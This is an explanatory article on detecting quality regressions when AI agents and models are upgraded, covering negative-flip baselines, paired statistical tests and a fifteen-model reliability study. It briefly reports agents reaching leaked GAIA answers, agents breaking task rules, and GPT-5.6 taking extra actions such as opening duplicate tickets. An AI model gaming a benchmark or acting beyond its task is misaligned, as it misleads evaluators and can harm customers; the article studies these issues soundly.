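Some of these flips would have happened even if the model had not changed. For example, an agent might always solve 60 of 100 tasks, solve 20 half the time and never solve the other 20. It would solve 70 tasks in the first run on average. Each of the 20 uncertain tasks has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of being solved in the first run but not in the second. Rerunning the same agent therefore gives about five negative flips on average, or 7% of the tasks solved the first time. The number of negative flips falls between two and nine in 96% of such comparisons. On average, another five tasks flip from failure to success, so the total score changes little.

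If p_i is the agent's success rate on task i, the expected number of negative flips in a rerun is Σ p_i(1 − p_i). Dividing by the expected number of successes gives the baseline negative flip rate, which also follows from the average success rate μ and the ICC:

baseline rate = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / Σ p_i = (1 − ICC)(1 − μ)

A less accurate or less consistent agent will seem to lose more of its successes even when nothing has changed. In two of its runs on *CRM-Agent-Bench*, an unchanged Gemini 3.8 Flash agent passed 480 tasks each time, but 15 successes became failures and 15 failures became successes, which is a negative flip rate of 3%. The rate was much higher in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran a coding agent twice on every task. The agent solved 30.5% of tasks on average, and the two runs disagreed on 12.3%. Half of those disagreements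 would be negative flips, or about 20% of the tasks it had solved.

An engineer has to measure the noise between repeated runs for the agent in question, because a figure from another agent could be far too high or too low. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated tests of tool calls at temperature zero with three models, and at most 2.7% of the items ever changed outcome. It recommends doing a small check with repeated runs and using the rest of the budget for other tests. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that looked for the causes of software failures. In the same scaffold, three passes with the model Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while three passes with the model Sol scored between 86.7% and 87.8%.

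### Finding the real losses

Running the old version against itself shows how many negative flips occur without a version change. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reran its existing coding agent in the same job queue as every candidate replacement, so that both faced the same conditions. Two sessions of the unchanged agent, each with four runs of 128 tasks, produced 103 and 97 successes out of 512. Only 35 tasks had both successes and failures across the eight runs. Based on the variation within tasks, the difference between two such sessions had a standard deviation of 1.44 percentage points, so a candidate would need to score about 3 points higher or lower to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation.

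Comparing the number of negative flips with the baseline can still miss real losses. Suppose that after an upgrade the agent always fails five of the 60 tasks it used to always solve, but always solves the 20 uncertain tasks. The success rate rises from 70% to 75%. The five lost tasks are negative flips, and the uncertain tasks no longer produce any. The total is therefore five, which is also the average number when the old version is rerun.

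To find those five, the shop has to run both versions several times and compare their success rates on each task. With three runs of each, even a change from three successes to none isn't significant at the 5% level in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two small sets of results. With five runs, if the old version always solved a task, the new one has to fail it at least four times for the change to be significant. With ten runs, five failures are enough. Testing 100 tasks this way can produce up to five false alarms on average, so the shop should rerun the tasks that seem to have changed and judge them on the new runs alone.

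*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this idea to 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with ten answers per question from each version. Its measure is the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which helps therapists decide whether a patient's improvement exceeds measurement error. The index is the change in a question's success rate divided by the standard error of the difference, and a change is reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the success rate fell reliably on 254 questions and rose reliably on 306. On half of these 560 questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by at least nine, which is far more than chance would explain.

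Cacioli also reports that the 254 losses were within the range that randomly shuffling the version labels could produce, which went up to 299. Giving each of the 560 changed questions a random direction produces almost exactly the same limit, so the comparison shows only that losses didn't outnumber gains by an unusual margin, not that the losses were noise.

For Llama 3 and 3.1, Cacioli compared the ten-answer results with the usual method of taking one answer at temperature zero. The single answer changed on 329 questions, but 83 of those (25%) had no reliable change. It stayed the same on 179 of the 425 questions with a reliable change. Some of those 179 changes may not be real, because the index uses the same standard error for every question. It counts a shift of two answers out of ten as reliable, but a question whose success rate stayed at 50% would shift at least that much in half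 of all comparisons.

The losses varied by subject. Llama 3.1 lost more physics questions than it gained, but improved in law, economics and psychology. Qwen 3 declined in law and improved in the other three subjects. A shop could similarly group its test requests into refunds, exchanges and complaints, because detecting a decline across a group takes fewer runs per request than detecting one in a single request.

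### Evidence from single responses

Most published evidence on version changes concerns single responses, where a model answers one question and takes no actions. In 2023, for example, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models and found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have found similar reversals in their successors.

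Sheng and Lu tried to predict which questions an update would break. They tested five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on multiple-choice, maths and programming problems. The signals they tried included the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the two versions' probabilities for the same text. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question that the update broke (a negative flip) as riskier than one the new version still gets right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

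No signal worked best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 in the five main pairs. On code and harder maths, comparing the two versions' probabilities added information more often, but the benefit depended on the pair. All these scores cover only questions that the old version had answered correctly, and a company rarely knows whether a live request meets that condition. When Sheng and Lu included every question, the score for low confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also occurs on questions that both versions get wrong.

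Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version repairs some negative flips but loses some of the new version's gains. Only one of the three reported cases had a clear net benefit, of 1.8 points (three problems) on a set of 164 programming problems.

The study also relies on one deterministic answer per question and version. These answers are reproducible, but they can't show whether the model's chance of success fell or was already near even. Cacioli's results for Llama 3 and 3.1, a pair this study also compares, suggest that this limitation matters. Most customers of hosted models couldn't use the more elaborate signals, because these require access to the model's internal values.

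*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) covers a larger range of models. Using the same prompts throughout, successive models from six families rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the ratings with people's. Newer models were not consistently better, and the same update could have opposite effects under two prompts. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with people on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% when the model rated the passage directly, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% when it scored the passage against a fixed list of questions. A company that has tuned a prompt to one version therefore needs to test that prompt on the new version.

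In the upgrade from Llama 3 to 3.1, 6.7% of all judgements went from right to wrong, and in the downgrade back to Llama 3, 21.8% did. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the judgements that the first model of each pair got right, but they fit the published accuracies only as shares of all judgements. Llama 3 was right about 23% of the time and Llama 3.1 about 38%, and that 15-point gap matches the difference between 21.8 and 6.7. The negative flip rate, measured as a share of the first model's correct judgements, is therefore roughly 29% for the upgrade and 57% for the downgrade.

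Yu and colleagues use the larger loss from downgrading to warn companies against returning to older models to save money. The warning is reasonable, but the difference follows from arithmetic. A downgrade breaks every judgement that the upgrade fixed. If the upgrade raised accuracy, it fixed more judgements than it broke, so the downgrade must break more than the upgrade did.

To check for noise, they ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one set of queries. Total agreement had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points. Individual ratings could still have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out, as in the examples above, but such a steady total across thousands of ratings suggests that few did. The check covered only one of the six families.

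Updates can also change the form of an answer, which matters when another program reads it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of exception, the signal a program raises when something goes wrong. A different exception type can crash software that expects the old one, even if the change is harmless to a human reader.

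In this small exploratory test, the researchers entered each prompt by hand three to five times in Claude's web interface and checked formatting by inspection. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. The researchers suggest an unannounced change in Anthropic's systems, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the failure. The examples show what changes to look for in an upgrade, but they don't measure how often those changes happen.

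### Version comparisons of whole agents

An update can affect an agent in more ways than a model alone, because the agent's model has to work with a scaffold and its tools. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an AstaBench benchmark finding that a stronger model slightly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised agents worse. MuninAI's developers had a related problem when they switched their agent to a model from another family. The software serving the model added stray markers to about 3% of the tool names in the prompt. The model then made tool calls with malformed inputs, a problem that a test of its answers alone wouldn't have found.

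A newer model in the same family doesn't always make a better agent. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) ran three successive Gemini Flash models in the same scaffold on 120 tasks. Version 3.6 completed 21.0% of the work, version 3.7 25.3%, and version 3.8 21.2%, with version 3.8 using 64% more tokens than 3.7. If these agents varied as much between runs as the coding agent above, the difference between two single passes over 120 tasks would have a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could account for the order. However, version 3.7 was also ahead by 3 points in a second trial, where the agents received feedback and could revise their work.

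*Claw-Eval* (2026) ran each task three times, which makes it possible to look at consistency too:

| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Solved sometimes but not always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4% |

The number of tasks solved on every run rose for both newer models, but so did the share solved on only some runs. Many of those may be tasks that the older model never solved, so users aren't necessarily worse off. The next upgrade will, however, be compared with a noisier baseline.

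An agent's scaffold changes far more often than its model. Qwen Code, a coding agent's scaffold, averaged ten releases a week between August 2025 and February 2026. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept one Qwen model fixed and tested 35 of those releases on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Two releases a day apart had the same 26% success rate, but the second used 52% more tokens, and the project's automated tests didn't flag the increase.

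Chance may explain some of the fluctuations in success, although the researchers say that the close match between the two runs rules it out. The two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in each release's average. With that much noise, 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points from worst to best. The observed span of 16 points suggests that some releases really did differ, but it's hard to tell which. Two given releases have to differ by about 7 points to stand out from noise, and one or two of the 34 pairs of consecutive releases would differ that much by chance.

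Both kinds of comparison usually start each version with an empty history, but a company may change models partway through a long project. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) simulated such swaps with agents that kept their records from earlier sessions. On one task, a small Qwen model scored about 35 points higher with the history of a larger one than with its own. In the reverse swap, the larger model took on some of the smaller one's habits and checked its work less. If the refund agent keeps notes on past cases, the shop should test a new model both with and without those notes.

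### Testing an upgrade with fewer runs

If the shop only wants to know whether the new version is worse overall, it can compare losses with gains. Chance flips go in both directions equally often, so an unchanged agent's losses behave like heads in a series of coin tosses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, turn this into a one-sided version of McNemar's test:

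p-value = probability of at least b heads in b + c fair tosses

With 12 losses and four gains, this probability is 3.8%, low enough to call the new version worse at the 5% level. The researchers built the test to check cheaper ways of running the same model. When they stored some of Llama 3.1's intermediate values at lower precision, accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. The separate error bars were too wide to show whether the drop was real, but the paired test gave a p-value below 0.002%. The exact calculation is slightly cautious for small benchmarks. In simulations with 500 items, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that it detected real differences about 3 percentage points less often than the approximate test.

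Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip, because the test ignores items that don't flip. They could remove almost half of MMLU-Pro and still keep most of the items that flipped. This works when the new version is nearly identical to the old one, but it's riskier for a real upgrade, which may break something the old version always did correctly.

Testers can also save runs by stopping as soon as the result is clear. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At its figure of $5 to $15 a run for a complex agent, testing 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every upgrade. The estimate of 100 runs fits a drop from 90% to 80% if the tester already knows the old version's pass rate precisely. If the tester has to measure both versions, the same test takes about 210 runs of each.

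Bhardwaj's tool uses the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the shop wants to detect a fall to 80%. After every run, it adds to a running total:

after a failure: ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.69

after a success: ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12

The shop rejects the new version if the total reaches 2.89 and accepts it if the total falls to −2.25. These limits give about a 5% chance of rejecting a version that is still at 90% and a 10% chance of accepting one that has dropped to 80%. Five failures in a row are enough to reject, and 20 successes in a row are enough to accept. If money runs out before the total reaches either limit, the tool reports "inconclusive" instead of "pass" or "fail".

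A version whose true rate is 90% or 80% needs about 54 runs on average, so the test saves a little under half of the runs. Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78% in experiments on his own tool, with five models and three scenarios. A saving that large is plausible when a version is far better or worse than the two rates in the test, since the test would stop after 20 runs for an agent that never fails. He also reports savings of up to 100% from analysing recorded runs, but recordings of the old version can't show how the new one will behave, so an upgrade test still needs new runs.

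Some development tools automate the decision. *AgentDevel* (2026) lists every task that changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass before it promotes a new version. Such a list needs the noise baseline too. In the example with 20 uncertain tasks, a rule that blocked any version with a negative flip would block an unchanged agent 99.7% of the time.

*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) keeps a permanent set of tests for agents that rewrite their own skills, and rolls back edits that make those tests fail. In an audit of 600 edits, half of them harmful, it wrongly rolled back 8% of the good edits and missed 11% of the harmful ones. At the same error rates, about 45% of rollbacks would be mistakes if only one edit in ten were harmful.

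Chishti and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each kind of risk, such as a 95% pass rate for database code, perfect formatting and no security violations, so that a gain in one area can't hide a loss in another. But a few runs are not enough to tell whether a version meets a limit. A version that formats its output correctly in all five test runs could still have a true success rate of only 55%. A shop can check formatting on hundreds of short outputs and save its expensive full runs for requests in which the agent moves money.

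## A study of fifteen models under repetition and perturbation

Most experiments so far test one kind of variation on a few models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They put the same agents through repeated runs, tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests, and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They conclude that agents became far more accurate over those two years but only slightly more reliable.

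### What the researchers ran

Each model answered 165 GAIA questions and handled 26 requests from the airline part of tau-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. These errors had distorted measures of confidence as well as accuracy, since an agent that solved a task and said so confidently would look overconfident if the answer key was wrong.

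The paper describes five ordinary runs of each task, followed by runs with one kind of change:

- Rephrasing: GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Faults: a program made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%.
- Formats: tools used different names and styles for the same data, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

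After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, that they settled on the list of metrics before the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice.

### The four dimensions and their average

The metrics cover four qualities that engineers look for in aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when nothing changes, and robustness is whether it still succeeds when conditions change. Predictability is whether it knows when it is likely to fail. Safety concerns how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do. The researchers combine the first three as follows:

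consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resource consistency)/3

robustness = (fault + format + rephrasing ratio)/3

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability)/3

The study uses the consistency scores and capped robustness ratios described earlier. Its predictability formula compares the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, with the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average squared difference between the two is called the Brier score. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

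The researchers also report two parts of predictability separately. Calibration is whether an agent that claims 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that gives every refund a confidence of 70% and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help the shop decide which refunds to check.

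Safety has its own formula and stays out of the average:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average because the worst failures are rare. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs still gets 0.99 for safety, which would raise its average. The researchers recommend treating any decline in safety as a reason to stop, whatever the other scores are. Even on its own, however, the safety score doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from more frequent minor violations. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of its runs also gets 0.99, so a shop would have to look at the violations themselves.

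A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of scientific papers, includes two objections to the preprint: equal weights suit hardly any particular use, and related metrics might count the same quality twice. Rabanser and colleagues accept the first point and invite users to choose their own weights. Double counting seems to be a small problem for the three dimensions, since the correlations between their final scores across the 15 agents are only about 0.2 to 0.4.

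### How much reliability improved

In the final results, which appear on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Three of the models show how the scores changed between releases. The GAIA figures are from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the tau-bench figures are from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5:

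| Model and release | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | tau-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
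| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | tau-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | tau-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Reliability rose by 0.19 on tau-bench and 0.10 on GAIA between the oldest and newest of these models. Rabanser and colleagues found the same contrast across all 15, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely any on GAIA. They suggest that reliable behaviour is easier on tau-bench because the agent has a small set of tools and a simulated database, whereas on GAIA it uses the open internet.

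About 60% of the rise in reliability on GAIA from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 comes from one score, which measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps when tools fail. GPT-5.2 kept 62%, while GPT-5.5 kept all of it.

Whether the gain in reliability counts as small depends partly on the scale. Accuracy can start near zero, but the least reliable agent in the study already scored 0.69 for reliability. The most reliable agent closed 58% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. It also closed 70% of the gap between the lowest accuracy and 100%. Measured this way, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than in the raw scores.

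Rabanser and colleagues concede in their essay that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the linear trend in the preprint's results continued, reliability would be perfect in about three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Whether the metrics are independent of accuracy

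Rabanser and colleagues describe all twelve of their metrics as independent of accuracy. In the final scores, accuracy correlates with overall reliability at about 0.92. By dimension, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

The formula for predictability shows that this metric depends on accuracy. A correlation between the metrics and accuracy doesn't prove dependence, since better training could improve both. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after every task, regardless of the outcome. Its predictability is 0.35 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, although its confidence reports are no better at distinguishing successes from failures. An agent that always reports its true average accuracy also scores higher when it is more accurate, with a predictability of 0.75 at 50% accuracy and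 0.91 at 90%.

Predictability also varies more between agents than consistency and robustness do. It accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in overall reliability that accompanies higher accuracy. Consistency and robustness are therefore better measures than overall reliability of whether agents have become steadier, and they have improved even less.

Discrimination is a better test of self-knowledge because it compares successes with failures. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on tau-bench but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the combined results scored only 0.54, so its operator would learn almost nothing by asking it which of its answers to check.

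### Similar actions in a different order

Agents that could solve a GAIA question often failed it on another attempt. GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60. With five runs, this means that two runs of the same question had the same result about 75% of the time. The best score on GAIA was 0.84, or about 90% agreement.

The agents' steps also varied. Averaged over the 15 agents and both benchmarks, trajectory consistency was 0.84 for how often each kind of action occurred and 0.70 for the sequence of actions. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and infer that agents choose similar actions each time but have trouble keeping to a stable plan.

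The gap between the frequency and sequence scores is weak evidence for that. With the paper's formulas, the sequence score can never be higher than the frequency score. Suppose one run makes five searches and then reads five pages, while another makes six searches and then reads four pages. Both search first and read afterwards, yet they get 0.99 for frequency and 0.90 for sequence, because replacing one step barely changes the frequencies but counts as a full edit. (The version on the group's web page takes a square root first, so the sequence score can be higher, but the two scores still aren't on the same scale.) A fairer test would shuffle each run's actions and check whether real runs match each other better than shuffled ones.

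Resource use was also harder to predict on GAIA. GPT-5.5's resource consistency was 0.61 there and 0.84 on tau-bench, which means the standard deviation of its use of a resource was typically about half the average on GAIA and about a sixth on tau-bench. On harder GAIA questions, most models' resource use became less predictable, and the Gemini and Claude models took many more actions.

### Why small models look consistent

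The study also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs.

Low accuracy could explain much of this. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the weakest models, had an outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA, far above GPT-5.5's 0.60. But Haiku solved only 12.9% of the questions on average, and a model that nearly always fails gets nearly the same result every time. Intraclass correlation adjusts for this and shows a much smaller gap, with about 0.56 for Haiku and 0.46 for GPT-5.5 after correcting for the small number of runs.

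An agent can be both accurate and consistent. One agent with 73.3% accuracy on GAIA had the same outcome consistency as Haiku. A buyer who chose a small model for its consistency might get an agent that consistently fails.

### Why tool faults did so little harm

The average robustness scores of the 15 agents are close to 1 for two of the three kinds of change. (The tau-bench column follows from the combined scores and the GAIA scores.)

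| Change | GAIA | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Changed formats | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Rephrased requests | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models now handle technical failures well. This seems to contradict the noise benchmarks described earlier, where an error on the first tool call lowered agents' accuracy by about 30 points and corrupting tool output more than halved success.

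The agents in the Princeton study probably met very few faults. The paper says that an agent may retry a failed call, but in the published pseudocode the fault injector retries the call itself. It makes up to three attempts, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, and passes an error to the agent only if all three fail. With faults injected into 20% of calls, the probability that an error reaches the agent is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1% per call. If the experiment's code matches the pseudocode, an agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of seeing a fault. If every injected fault reached the agent, the chance would be 89%.

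The faults were also easy to recognise. Nine in ten were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, and the rest were truncated, malformed or empty replies. None put a plausible but wrong value into an otherwise normal reply, a fault that agents in Kraishan's experiment noticed much less often than an explicit error. AgentNoiseBench, by contrast, tuned its noise to do as much damage as possible while leaving the tasks solvable.

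Changes of format were mild for a similar reason. When the researchers renamed a tool's input from "reservation_id" to "reservationId", they put the new name in the agent's instructions and translated it back before the tool ran, so the agent only had to follow the current instructions. In StressWeb, by contrast, a single click no longer did what it had done before, and some agents never found out why. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small part of what can change around an agent. They didn't test moving data to a new database structure or switching to a new version of a service.

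GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its accuracy on GAIA, which remains hard to explain. The few visible faults should not have caused such a large drop, and no other model lost more than 5% there. Some other difference between the two sets of runs may have contributed.

### Sensitivity to wording

Rephrasing caused the largest losses. On GAIA, the 15 agents kept an average of 82% of their accuracy, with individual scores ranging from 66% to 100%. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents can cope with broken tools but lose accuracy when a question is reworded. They argue that rephrasing does less harm on tau-bench because only a few sequences of actions are possible, while on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can start a different search and lead the agent further off course.

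Changes to the content of the questions could matter more than typos and informal style. The format changes on GAIA also put the question in lower case, rewrote dates and added "please" and "thank you", yet agents lost only about 2% of their accuracy. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve every detail when paraphrasing, but the only automatic filter the paper describes removed paraphrases shorter than ten characters.

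One of the paper's example paraphrases makes the question easier. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase mentions both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. Other paraphrases could make a question harder by dropping a detail or a required answer format. Some of the 18% average loss may therefore come from paraphrases that changed the question. Measuring how much would require reading the paraphrases and comparing the results on those that kept the full meaning.

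On tau-bench, the contrast between formats and wording almost disappears (0.92 and 0.90). Both scores there depend on very few runs.

### How few runs lie behind the tau-bench scores

The paper reports five ordinary runs per task, which would be 130 runs on tau-bench. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% doesn't correspond to any whole number of successes out of 130, but it matches 62 out of 78, which would be three runs per task. The accuracies of GPT-5.2 (47 out of 78) and Claude 3 Haiku (16 out of 78) also fit three runs per task but not five.

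Their outcome consistency scores also fit. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 matches five tasks with mixed results out of 26, and GPT-5.2's 0.795 matches six, so the newer model's improvement is one fewer mixed task. Haiku had seven. With only three runs, an agent whose results were coin tosses would score 0.33 on average instead of zero.

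The format test seems to have had one run per task. GPT-5.5's ratio of 0.92 matches 19 successes in 26 runs, compared with about 20.7 expected from its ordinary accuracy. Run-to-run variation alone could easily produce that difference. The tau-bench scores are good enough to distinguish GPT-5.5 from a 2024 model on accuracy, but not to rank recent models on robustness.

Large changes in safety are visible even with so few runs. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 of its 78 runs, and GPT-5.5 in five. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity was 0.6, close to Haiku's 0.7. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate, but their scale makes violations look milder. It records a violation as medium when the judging model rates it between 6 and 8 out of 10, a range defined as high in that model's instructions. GPT-4o did all the judging, so its mistakes also affect these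 scores.

### Scaffolds, settings and corrections

The study tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, so the results describe the models in those scaffolds. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect performance. According to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, another benchmark from the same research group, in the Claude Code scaffold than in the group's own.

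The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't have that setting and ran on their providers' defaults. Differences between reasoning and other models may therefore partly reflect temperature. The researchers warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The KTH experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because its variation between passes didn't fall at temperature zero.

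Before producing the final results, the group also found three ways agents could get at GAIA's answers. The answers were in a file that the agent could open, some folder names revealed which benchmark it was, and copies of the answers were available online. The group removed the answers and the names and blocked common sites that hosted copies. It also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Faults like these affect consistency as well as accuracy, because a task that fails in every run counts as perfectly consistent.

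The error in the preprint's outcome consistency formula had the opposite effect, because it gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The preprint's scores ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75, while the corrected averages over both benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87. The formula isn't the only reason for the change, since the two sets include different models, but the older range makes agents look less consistent than they are. The group says its overall finding held after the corrections and the addition of newer models.

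### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. If models keep getting more accurate, measuring reliability separately might become unnecessary.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect. Until then, accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. They add that accuracy under normal conditions doesn't show how an agent performs when conditions change. In their essay, they estimate that reliability would stop mattering for an agent working alone on important tasks only once its accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent handling 10,000 refund requests for a shop would make 100 mistakes at 99% accuracy and ten at 99.9%.

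The study's results support part of this reply. Three agents had average accuracies between 79% and 80% and overall reliability scores of 0.84 to 0.86, so the combined score would hardly help a buyer choose between them. Their individual metrics differed more. Discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, and consistency in the order of steps from 0.63 to 0.78. At lower accuracy, even the combined score can differ between agents with similar accuracy. Two agents that solved 33.2% and 34.4% of GAIA had reliability scores of 0.72 and 0.79.

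Rabanser and colleagues also reply that they expect agents to stay far from perfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This is less convincing, because a shop's refund requests don't get harder when a new benchmark comes out. On a narrow and stable job, an agent might become accurate enough that consistency stops being a concern, though the shop would still have to check what happens when its database or its customers' requests change.

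### Models released since

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. The group hadn't yet run Claude Opus 4.8, and there were no results for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5. The study's trend therefore ends in May 2026.

In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data company Toloka tested 18 models on business tasks using a stricter measure, the share of tasks a model solved in all five of its runs. GPT-5.5 had the best result at 52%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36%.

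Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 scored between 4 and 9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on Toloka's tasks, even though the GPT-5.6 model Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent benchmarks. Toloka found the decline by comparing the models on the same tasks. Its staff reviewed all 153 workflows whose results had changed strongly. In two-thirds of those that got worse, the new model had written a wrong value or done something extra, such as opening a duplicate ticket or making more changes after the correct one. A refund agent that took extra actions like these could refund a customer twice.

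## Quality changes observed in deployed agents

Deployed agents change between planned upgrades when a developer adjusts a setting, edits the standing instructions or replaces software on its servers. Customers know when to test a planned upgrade because it has a name and a date, but users often notice the effects of changes made between upgrades before anyone can tell them the cause.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

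In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
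| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn after an hour's pause | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt limiting the length of messages | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

By these dates, only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days, and none was active between 10 and 16 April, although news reports described all three as overlapping. The model weights stayed the same throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three*. Companies that called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) saw no change. The changes were in the scaffold and its settings, so a user who checked the model's name would have seen no difference.

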